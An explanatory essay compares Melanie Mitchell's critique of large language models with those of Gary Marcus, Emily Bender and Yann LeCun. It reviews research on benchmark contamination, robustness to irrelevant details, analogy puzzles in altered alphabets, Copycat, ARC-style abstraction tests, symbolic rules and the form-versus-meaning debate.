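# Melanie Mitchell compared with Gary Marcus, Emily Bender and Yann LeCun as critics of AI

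## The four critics and what they agree on about language models

Melanie Mitchell, Gary Marcus, Emily Bender and Yann LeCun are researchers who argue publicly that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fall well short of human intelligence. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually then train it further to converse, follow instructions and reason. Journalists often group the four as "AI skeptics", but they come from different fields and disagree about what LLMs lack. LeCun now chairs a company that is building a rival kind of system.

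Mitchell is a computer scientist and the James B. Alley Jr. Professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico. She studies abstraction (picking out the general idea behind particular cases) and analogy (seeing that situations with different parts share a structure). Her best-known books are *Complexity: A Guided Tour* (2009) and *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019).

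Marcus is a cognitive scientist and an emeritus professor at New York University. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that human thought depends on manipulating symbols, which the neural networks of the time did not do. In *Rebooting AI* (2019, with Ernest Davis) and a widely read newsletter, he has since argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs.

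Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn the meaning of language from its form alone. In 2021 she and three co-authors nicknamed LLMs "stochastic parrots". Her book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, *The AI Con*, came out in 2025.

LeCun is one of the founders of modern neural-network research and won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor. He joined Meta in 2013, set up its AI research lab, became its chief AI scientist and left at the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that within a month of announcing his departure, he was in talks to raise money for a startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at New York University, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yann LeCun*. AMI Labs aims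 to build world models, which are internal representations of how things work that let a system predict what will happen and plan.

### How an LLM learns, and what "understanding" would add

Mitchell explains how language models are trained in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. A training program gives the network a stretch of text with the last word missing. The network turns the words into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", it should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The program then compares the prediction with the actual next word, calculates which of the network's internal weights pushed the prediction in the wrong direction, and adjusts them slightly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model,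 had about 175 billion such weights. Repeating this process over enormous quantities of web pages, books and transcripts produces a system that writes fluently.

In one later stage of training, human workers choose the best of several responses, and developers use those choices to make the model more helpful and less likely to produce dangerous material. Other stages teach it to write code or work through hard mathematics. The term "autocomplete", often used to dismiss language models, describes only the first stage.

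None of this settles whether the finished system understands what it writes. The question can sound like a quarrel over a word, but it has a practical side. If a system has only learned which words go together, its users have less reason to expect it to cope with a situation that its training text did not cover. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed the argument shortly after ChatGPT appeared; the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the article in 2023. (David Krakauer is a colleague of Mitchell's at Santa Fe.)

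Mitchell and Krakauer describe two sides. Researchers on one side hold that LLMs understand language and can reason in a general way, if not yet at a human level. They point to the quality of the models' text and to high scores on tests of reading and inference, both of which improve as models grow. Researchers on the other side say that word prediction has taught the models the form of language without the meaning, because a model has no experience of the things words refer to. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", a word that a person connects to a sensation but an LLM can connect only to other words. For this view they cite Bender's papers and an essay by LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". In a 2022 survey, 480 language researchers split almost evenly, with 51 percent agreeing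 that a model that learns only from text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Mitchell and Krakauer only partly agree with the second camp. They think human understanding rests on concepts, which they describe as compact mental models of causes and effects that people use to predict, generalize and draw analogies. They judged that LLMs of the time lacked these abilities, apart from "limited sparks". But they leave open whether huge systems of statistical correlation might achieve the same results by other means, and they suggest that AI may have produced new, nonhuman modes of understanding. They also say that the available psychological tests cannot settle whether LLMs understand. Their position is more cautious than LeCun and Browning's "never", and Mitchell has kept to it. When Riley asked her in March 2026 whether LLMs have the world models needed to deal with novelty,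 she said she did not think they had that capacity "yet" (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*).

### Criticisms that most of them share

Mitchell's most developed criticism is of benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that AI companies use to advertise new models. She presented it in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and wrote it up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. A high score may overstate a model's ability if the questions, or similar ones, were in its training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

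A model may also find a shortcut. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a system reads an argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores. Then researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the correct answer. When they altered the questions to remove the clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

Testing language models with human exams raises a further problem, because the exams rely on assumptions about the people who take them. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things a lawyer does. In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Mitchell and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agree that passing doesn't show the same about a model.

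Bender made a related argument in 2021, when she and several colleagues wrote that no benchmark can stand in for general ability. Marcus does treat benchmark scores as evidence in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, a December 2024 newsletter post in which he cites a rise from 34.3 to 35.1 on one test as a sign that progress had slowed. LeCun's main objection concerns what a system can learn from text, so it does not depend on test scores.

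Mitchell and Marcus also emphasize robustness, meaning consistent performance when someone rewords or alters a problem in ways that should not matter. Mitchell has run experiments that test for it. Marcus says he warned in 1998 that neural networks would have trouble with abstract reasoning and unusual cases, and that the evidence since then has supported him.

Mitchell, Bender and Marcus also discuss how people respond to chatbots. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple chatbot, Eliza, and found that people credited it with understanding. Mitchell worries that fluent LLMs have the same effect on a larger scale, and she told Riley that talk of "devious" and "scheming" systems is now influencing politicians. With her parrot image, Bender similarly argues that readers supply the meaning they think they find in the text. Marcus is concerned with the consequences, and says he predicted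 in 2022 that chatbots would contribute to deaths such as suicides, which he says began to happen the next year. Because people are quick to see a mind in fluent text, their impressions are poor evidence that a system understands, but this does not show that it lacks understanding.

That is why the critics ask for independent, controlled tests of what companies claim. Mitchell's example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. A board of experts declared the ability genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that the horse had been reading faces, because it failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Mitchell thinks too few people in AI research do the kind of testing Pfungst did. Marcus makes much the same complaint about journalists, who in his view repeat company optimism without checking it,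 and Bender and Hanna host a podcast that picks apart such claims. LeCun, by contrast, spoke for a large AI company until 2025 and now makes claims on behalf of his own company, and those claims need outside testing as much as anyone's.

### The kiwi problem

LLMs are capable systems. Mitchell's Yale Review essay credits AI with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with helping people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. Since she wrote it, AI systems have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, with proofs that computers have checked, and the best models often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mitchell asks how such systems can also get a problem like this wrong: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice Friday's number, five of them slightly undersized. How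 many has he got?

The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the five smaller kiwis still count. In the study Mitchell describes, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted those five and answered 185.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 ways and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. In one variant, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. GPT-4o fell from 94.9 percent correct to 63.1, and o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the study, fell from 92.7 to 77.4. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 80.7 to 18.0. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same question first, without the extra clause, generally did not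 restore their accuracy. The team hypothesized that LLMs copy reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason formally.

Apple's result on changed names and numbers looks weak. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that Apple's new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, which explains some of the remaining change. They did not examine the irrelevant clauses, where the drops were far bigger.

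Apple never released its questions with irrelevant clauses added, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used 945 replacements written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models showed much the same drop in accuracy as in 2024. But many of the added clauses were ambiguous, such as a second price for the same item. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the added clause truly irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. On those, the drop shrank to between zero and two percentage points, even for GPT-4o. The post concludes that the models were sensibly treating the extra information as if it mattered.

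This is a serious objection to the Apple result, but it does not explain the kiwi mistake, because no ordinary reading of the question removes an undersized kiwi from the count. Having one LLM pick the clauses that other LLMs should ignore is also somewhat circular, since it may pick those that are easy for LLMs to ignore. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt the questions and had people choose the clauses. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, still made the mistake.

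Qu and Gomes then looked inside that model and found that it strips away the story, plans which operations to perform, fills in the numbers, and calculates. The irrelevant clause disrupts the planning stage. Doubling the output of 134 small components involved in planning corrected 51 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 19 percent for components chosen at random. So the failure was real, at least in this model, but it was a local fault in an orderly procedure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was only matching surface patterns.

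Newer models generally do better, but unevenly. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 points when the names and numbers in problems changed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested models on competition mathematics in scrambled formats. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell 3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell 8 percent, while two open models lost about half of theirs. Most of the open models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) stayed accurate when 32 irrelevant rules were added to a logic problem.

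Other results are less reassuring. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that adding two irrelevant details to math word problems in Bangla lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20 percent. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at predicting what short programs do, but its accuracy fell by about a fifth when the programs' inputs changed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not fall. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by almost 15 points in its slower "thinking" mode. Companies have since replaced most of these models too.

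The kiwi problem is therefore out of date as a description of the best models in late 2026. The broader claim that Mitchell uses it to illustrate has more support. She adopts the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that excel at one problem and fail at a similar one. Skill at one task predicts skill at similar tasks much less reliably in LLMs than in people, and the spread of results above roughly fits this pattern.

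### The label "skeptic"

Marcus accepts the label of skeptic and defends it. In a December 2024 post, he answers the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had divided the debate into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake. Marcus argues that skeptics are useful partly because they predict roadblocks and propose other routes, and he lists his own predictions as evidence. The one miss he admits is that machines solved the Winograd schemas, a set of pronoun puzzles meant to test common sense, sooner than he expected.

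Bender objects first to the word "AI", which she and Hanna regard as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. Calling her skeptical of AI assumes that there is a single thing to be skeptical or hopeful about.

LeCun is skeptical only of LLMs as a method. He told WIRED that the idea of extending them to human-level intelligence is "complete nonsense", a remark quoted in eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*, and he has started a company to build more capable machines with a different method.

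Mitchell told Riley that "die-hard AI haters" exist but that she is not one of them, since she works in AI and finds it fascinating. In her NeurIPS write-up, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she treats skepticism as an ordinary part of science, in which researchers should doubt their own and other people's hypotheses and design experiments that could prove them wrong. She objects that people who publish such experiments on AI are called "AI skeptics" or "AI deniers" as a term of abuse, and told that their negative results are not worth publishing because the technology is improving so fast. The kiwi result did become outdated quickly, but it took further experiments of the same kind to show this.

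## Abstraction and analogy: what Mitchell says is missing

Mitchell traces jagged intelligence to a difference in how people and language models deal with novelty. One of her examples is the word "bridge". A child learns it from structures that carry people across rivers, and later understands talk of bridging a gender gap. Abstraction is picking out the general idea of connecting two separated sides, and analogy is seeing that the river and the gender gap share that structure. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell (2023) describes abstract reasoning as finding a rule or pattern from limited experience and applying it to new situations.

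Mitchell's argument about LLMs has three premises. People handle a new situation by mapping it onto concepts they already have. A model without this ability has to get its right answers some other way, often from shortcuts like the telltale words BERT relied on. Shortcuts stop working when conditions change. If these premises are true, such a model will do well on familiar problems and fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones.

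One could object that current models do have the ability, or that they have abstractions of their own, unlike human ones, that hold up just as well. Mitchell's experiments bear on both possibilities, and most of them derive from a program she helped write in the 1980s.

### Copycat

As a doctoral student, Mitchell worked with Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter had proposed studying analogy with puzzles that need almost no knowledge of the world. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people say ijl. Mitchell and Hofstadter built Copycat, a program that solves such puzzles, including harder ones such as what xyz should change to if abc changes to abd.

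Copycat begins with the bare strings. Small pieces of code called codelets run one at a time to inspect them. One codelet may detect that b follows a in the alphabet and record a link between them. Another may propose that the a in abc corresponds to the x in xyz, because each is the leftmost letter in its string. The program chooses the next codelet at random, with better odds for those that look promising. Codelets can also break links that others have made.

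Copycat also has a network of concepts such as "successor", "leftmost", "first" and "opposite". Finding an instance of a concept makes that concept more active, so the program looks for more instances of it and of its neighbors in the network. Copycat usually soon describes the first change as "replace the rightmost letter with its successor". It matches c with z, tries to apply the description, and gets stuck, because its alphabet does not loop back to a and so z has no successor.

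When Copycat gets stuck, its temperature rises. The temperature is a number that measures how badly the program's links fit together, and the higher it is, the more random the program's choices become. Copycat then breaks some of its links and tries others, with z now highly active. Since z is the last letter of the alphabet and a is the first, a codelet may match a with z. That activates the concept "opposite", so right becomes left and successor becomes predecessor. The description becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", and the answer is wyz. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this kind of change conceptual slippage. Extending "bridge" from rivers to the gender gap is a larger change of the same kind.

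Copycat finds wyz in only a minority of runs. Its most common answer is xyd, which just replaces the last letter with d. But the runs that produce wyz tend to finish at a lower temperature, so wyz is the better answer by the program's own measure.

A conventional rule-based system would need an instruction like "if the last letter is z, work backwards". Copycat has no such instruction and no fixed order of steps. The reversal results from many small random choices. Copycat is not a neural network either, because its concepts were written by hand and it learns nothing from data. So it shows that a computer can do flexible mapping in a world of 26 letters, but it does not show where the concepts would come from in a larger one.

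### The same puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did about as well as university students, or better, on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter puzzles. They concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without specific training. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West suspected that GPT-3 was reproducing training data, and they gave it puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, on which it did much worse than people.

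Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of this test. They moved between two and 20 letters of the alphabet out of place, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each puzzle. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75 percent of the simplest puzzles, compared with 49 percent for GPT-3, 45 percent for GPT-4 and 35 percent for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger. Both people and models did badly on the hardest puzzles, of which people solved only 26 percent.

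Lewis and Mitchell also altered two of the other tests. In one, solvers filled in the missing last number in a grid. When the gap was moved, GPT-4's score fell from 81 percent to 48, while people's rose from 72 to 77. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either score. In the other test, solvers chose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78 percent in both cases.

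Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, including Mitchell, added children to the comparison in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024, published in a journal in 2026). They gave short puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, first using the Latin alphabet, then the Greek alphabet, then an invented list of symbols.

| Percent correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
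|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models did better than the children with the familiar alphabet, but all four did worse with symbols. In further tests, the models could still apply a rule to symbols if it didn't depend on the order of the list, such as "repeat the last letter", but they had much more difficulty with order-dependent rules such as "go back one" or "skip one". They also sometimes gave literal answers like xyd, which the adults and children never did.

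### The counting objection

The strongest reply is Webb, Holyoak and Lu's *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argue that scrambled-alphabet puzzles test counting as well as analogy, because a model must count along the new alphabet to find each letter's position, and language models are known to count badly. A person who understood the analogy but lost count would also fail.

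To test this, they gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It typically used code to count without being told to, and its accuracy matched that of people. Ordinary GPT-4 did significantly worse. Many of the coding version's mistakes also followed a valid but less abstract rule, at about the same rate as people's mistakes. The trio add that they invented the number grids, so those could not have been in GPT-3's training data.

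Lewis and Mitchell answer that the puzzles don't require counting. Someone can see which letter follows b in a scrambled alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had kept arithmetic out of the letter world because they wanted to study analogy in general. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models understood the altered alphabets. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly and nearly always named the previous one correctly. The coding version did less well on puzzles that are harder to turn into arithmetic, such as putting a jumbled string back in order.

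The check is good evidence against the claim that GPT-4 could not follow the new alphabet. It is weaker evidence against the broader point that the model may recognize the analogy but make a mistake applying it, since a puzzle takes several such steps in a row. The code experiment does not isolate counting either. Webb's team told ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas the coding version could also write out its reasoning, so the improvement might come from the code or from the written reasoning. The number grids are harder for Webb's side to explain, because moving a gap requires no extra counting.

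Most of these tests required older models to answer immediately, with the coding version of GPT-4 as the main exception. Lewis and Mitchell say they left reasoning models for later work. The results are good evidence that GPT-4's analogies were fragile in 2023 and 2024, but little evidence about newer models trained to work through a problem before answering. Some evidence from inside the networks also supports Webb's view. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which Webb co-wrote, suggests that reasoning in neural networks depends on symbol-like mechanisms that emerge in training.

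### Right answers, unintended rules

Mitchell's group tested reasoning models on puzzles made of colored grids. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that each show a few grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2023 Mitchell and two colleagues released ConceptARC, an easier set built around 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids. A solver who has grasped a concept should succeed across its variations. GPT-4 did far worse than people on ConceptARC that year.

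Then OpenAI's o3 reached 88 percent on a set of ARC puzzles, a result that Chollet called a breakthrough. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), with Mitchell as senior author, asked in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* whether o3 was using the ideas the puzzles were meant to test. (The study first appeared in October 2025 under another title, and NeurIPS 2026 has accepted it.) The researchers gave ConceptARC to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the completed grid. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

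Models normally receive ARC grids as text, with a digit for each color. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color digit, and delete the first two. This fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to pick the second-smallest of the rarest digits, which happened to give the right answer.

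With text input and Python, o3 solved 76 percent of the puzzles, compared with 73 percent for people. But it gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27 percent of its correct grids. The figure was similar for Gemini, about 19 percent for Claude and about 7 percent for people, although the team could not classify another 19 percent of the human rules.

When the models received the grids as images, accuracy fell to 29 percent for o3, 7 percent for Claude and 6 percent for Gemini, partly because they got the size of the grids wrong. But o3 stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the puzzles, Gemini for 24 percent and Claude for 14 percent. So accuracy alone can overstate a model's grasp of abstract ideas in text and understate it in images.

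The study showed people pictures, and nobody has checked whether people who saw only digits would also use odd numerical rules. Beger and colleagues concede this, but reply that others had credited models with humanlike reasoning based on scores from the same text format. A model may also not have used the rule it stated, though in the cases they examined, the grid matched the stated rule more than 90 percent of the time. The results are consistent with a good deal of abstraction, since o3 gave the intended rule for nearly three quarters of its correct grids.

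In a small follow-up, the team replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" and tested GPT-5.2 on the original ARC puzzles. Its accuracy fell from 77 and 81 percent in two runs to 63 and 67 percent. This resembles the result with altered alphabets, but GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model and the puzzles didn't require it to count positions in a list. The team attributes the drop to training on ARC puzzles, which had tied the model's skill to the usual digits. The symbols may also be harder for a model to read.

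### Using a rule in more than one way

A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than produce the next answer. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), the group's second NeurIPS 2026 paper, tests whether models can too. For each of 400 public ARC puzzles, models had to use the rule in five ways: write a program that carries it out, judge whether new examples follow it, make up an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

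The five models, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63 and 89 percent of the puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 new puzzles the team wrote by hand, the best model solved 64 percent in the ordinary way and passed all five tests on 8 percent.

Some of this drop comes simply from requiring a solver to pass several tests. A solver with an independent 80 percent chance on each of five tests would pass them all only a third of the time. The researchers therefore compared five different tests with five repeats of the same kind of test, on puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. The different tests exposed a failure in 25.5 percent of trials and the repeats in 20.2 percent. This small gap almost disappears when the task of making up an example is left out, so much of the problem may be that the model is inconsistent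 even on the same kind of test.

The failures are more telling in cases where a model had already written a program that solved the puzzle correctly. By the paper's counts, the models still failed about 16 percent of the time when they had to make up an example of the same rule, and about 10 percent of the time when they had to work backwards. These failures are hard to reconcile with a firm understanding of the rule. But most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and Claude's score on all five uses fell from 38 percent to 22 percent without its thinking budget, so more thinking might well raise the scores. The 8 percent figure is also difficult to interpret because nobody gave the five tests to people.

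Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, looked for abstractions inside the models. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, on ConceptARC's 16 concepts and tested models whose weights are public. The best model got 63 percent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than a quarter of the puzzles. The models' internal representations of the puzzles formed clear groups. Puzzles that involved moving an object lay close together even when their rules differed a great deal, and so did those that involved recoloring or removing one. The groups did not follow ConceptARC's broader concepts, such as "inside and outside".

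This result does not fully support either side. The models had formed abstractions that applied across very different puzzles, which is more than matching surface features. But these were mostly not the abstractions that Mitchell and her colleagues had built the puzzles around. That favors the idea that models have concepts of their own, though the low rate of solving all ten grids suggests that those concepts are not yet dependable enough. It would help to know whether people's brains group the puzzles differently.

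### Six principles for testing machines

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow their methods from people who study animals and babies, who also cannot explain how they solve a problem. She set out six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and Mitchell published a version in *AI Magazine* in 2026:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing.
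2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and design control experiments that could rule out other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
5. Separate competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a particular test).
6. Study the errors, and value negative results.

Her fullest example of the second principle concerns a 2007 study in which infants watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, nearly all the infants reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others.

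In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped but never bounced when it was pushed down. When they varied the bouncing, the infants tended to choose the character from the scene where the climber bounced. When it bounced in both scenes, they split evenly. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to see. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

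Mitchell says this kind of exchange is normal in psychology and rare in AI. The dispute over altered alphabets is one of the closer parallels, and Webb's objection applies Mitchell's own fifth principle. Babies may fail to search for a hidden toy because they forget it, even if they know it still exists, and GPT-4 may similarly fail a letter puzzle because it miscounts. AI researchers also study systems that can be withdrawn before a dispute is settled. Babies did not change during the 17-year argument about the helper, but GPT-3 was no longer available by the time Lewis and Mitchell came to test it on the number grids.

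## Symbols, meaning and world models: what the other three say is missing

Mitchell's experiments show failures of abstraction but don't establish what a machine would need to overcome them. Marcus, Bender and LeCun each give a more definite answer, and they disagree with one another.

### Marcus: rules that work for any value

In the 1990s Marcus trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could then copy even numbers they had never seen, but they failed systematically on odd ones, as Marcus told Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*. Even numbers in binary end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1, so the networks had never needed to produce a 1 in the last place. A person who understands the rule "copy whatever you see" can copy odd numbers too.

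Marcus argues that AI needs explicit machinery for variables and rules. Someone who knows the rule x = y + 2 can put any number in place of y and do the addition. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay for Nautilus, he argues that people depend on such operations in mathematics and logic, and probably in language and common sense too. Neural networks usually approximate a rule from examples, so they become unreliable when a problem is far from those examples. He would still use neural networks for what they do well, such as recognizing syllables and objects, and he praises AlphaFold, a hybrid system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins.

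Browning and LeCun replied to Marcus in Noema magazine in 2022. They agreed that humanlike AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but saw no reason for engineers to build the ability in. They argued that people invented symbols to communicate and that each person learns to use them, so a network could learn too. They also thought a built-in module would interfere with learning, because networks learn through many small adjustments and a module that works with discrete symbols can't be adjusted gradually. They admitted that the systems of the time were unreliable. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness, for example, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle. Browning and LeCun expected more training to reduce such mistakes, whereas Marcus took them as a sign that the machinery for manipulating symbols was missing.

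Yang and colleagues found that symbol-like mechanisms had emerged in training, which supports Browning and LeCun. Marcus had already allowed for this result in *The Algebraic Mind*, where he argued that a network can succeed if its parts work as a symbol system. But if training produces those parts, engineers have less reason to build them.

Critics also say that Marcus has stretched the word "hybrid". His 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, cited as support the fact that LLMs do better when they can run Python code, since code consists of symbols. An anonymous commenter in a forum thread on the essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, answered that by this standard the big AI companies have been "winning" with Marcus's method since 2022. This is a weak source, but the objection is fair. If any LLM with access to a calculator counts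 as a hybrid, Marcus's claim holds, but it no longer distinguishes his position from that of the companies he criticizes. He can reply that leading researchers spent years dismissing symbols. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared belief in reasoning with formal symbols to belief in the ether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light.

Marcus and LeCun have also quarreled over credit. According to Marcus, LeCun claimed in 2018 that Marcus hated deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and had only just noticed its merits. Marcus later wrote, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, that LeCun "has shifted to my position". They agree that LLMs understand language only superficially, but the Noema essay shows that they disagree on the remedy.

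Mitchell's disagreement with Marcus is easiest to see in the Copycat puzzle about xyz. A system that perfectly applied the rule "replace the last letter with its successor" would still get stuck at z, which has no successor. Marcus wants machines that can apply a rule to any value, but explicit variables alone would not explain how a mind notices that a rule no longer fits and finds a better one, which is what Mitchell wants to know.

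### Bender: form without meaning

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, includes a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts replying to A in B's place.

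Small talk goes well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can send back a suitably enthusiastic reply. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give useful advice.

Bender and Koller define "form" as the observable marks and sounds of language, and "meaning" as the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to convey, which usually involves something outside language. A system trained only on form gets no evidence about that relation, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes. Bender and her co-authors made the same claim about LLMs in 2021, calling them "stochastic parrots" that combine forms according to their statistics, "without any reference to meaning".

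The bear is no longer a good example, since a current chatbot would give sensible advice. Bender could answer that the chatbot is repackaging the words of people who knew about bears. But then the argument would not predict an observable failure, and it would depend on how one defines meaning. It also applies to fewer systems than it once did. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from training data that included more than form, such as pictures paired with text. Many current models are trained on images and on the results of running the programs they write.

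Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, challenge Bender's view with evidence from inside the models. They define understanding as grasping how things are connected, and they describe three levels of it:

- concepts, which link different descriptions of the same thing
- facts about the world, including changes in it
- general principles that explain many facts at once

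Their best-known example of a concept is a pattern of activity that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in photographs and in descriptions in several languages. When the researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. So the pattern affected what the model wrote, rather than only accompanying mentions of the bridge.

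This is strong evidence against the idea that LLMs only match surface patterns. It is weaker evidence against Bender, because a model could connect every description of a bridge with every other and still, on her definition, lack the link to what speakers mean. The photographs don't settle the question either, because a model that learns from them is not learning from linguistic form alone. The two sides partly mean different things by "understanding". Beckmann and Queloz also accept that models use shallow shortcuts alongside these richer mechanisms, which may help explain why the models' abilities are so uneven.

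In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal in the 1950s, and she says that even then it tied together a varied set of research problems. People now use it for systems that predict protein shapes, play chess, recommend products, match faces and generate text. She argues that using one name for all of these creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly.

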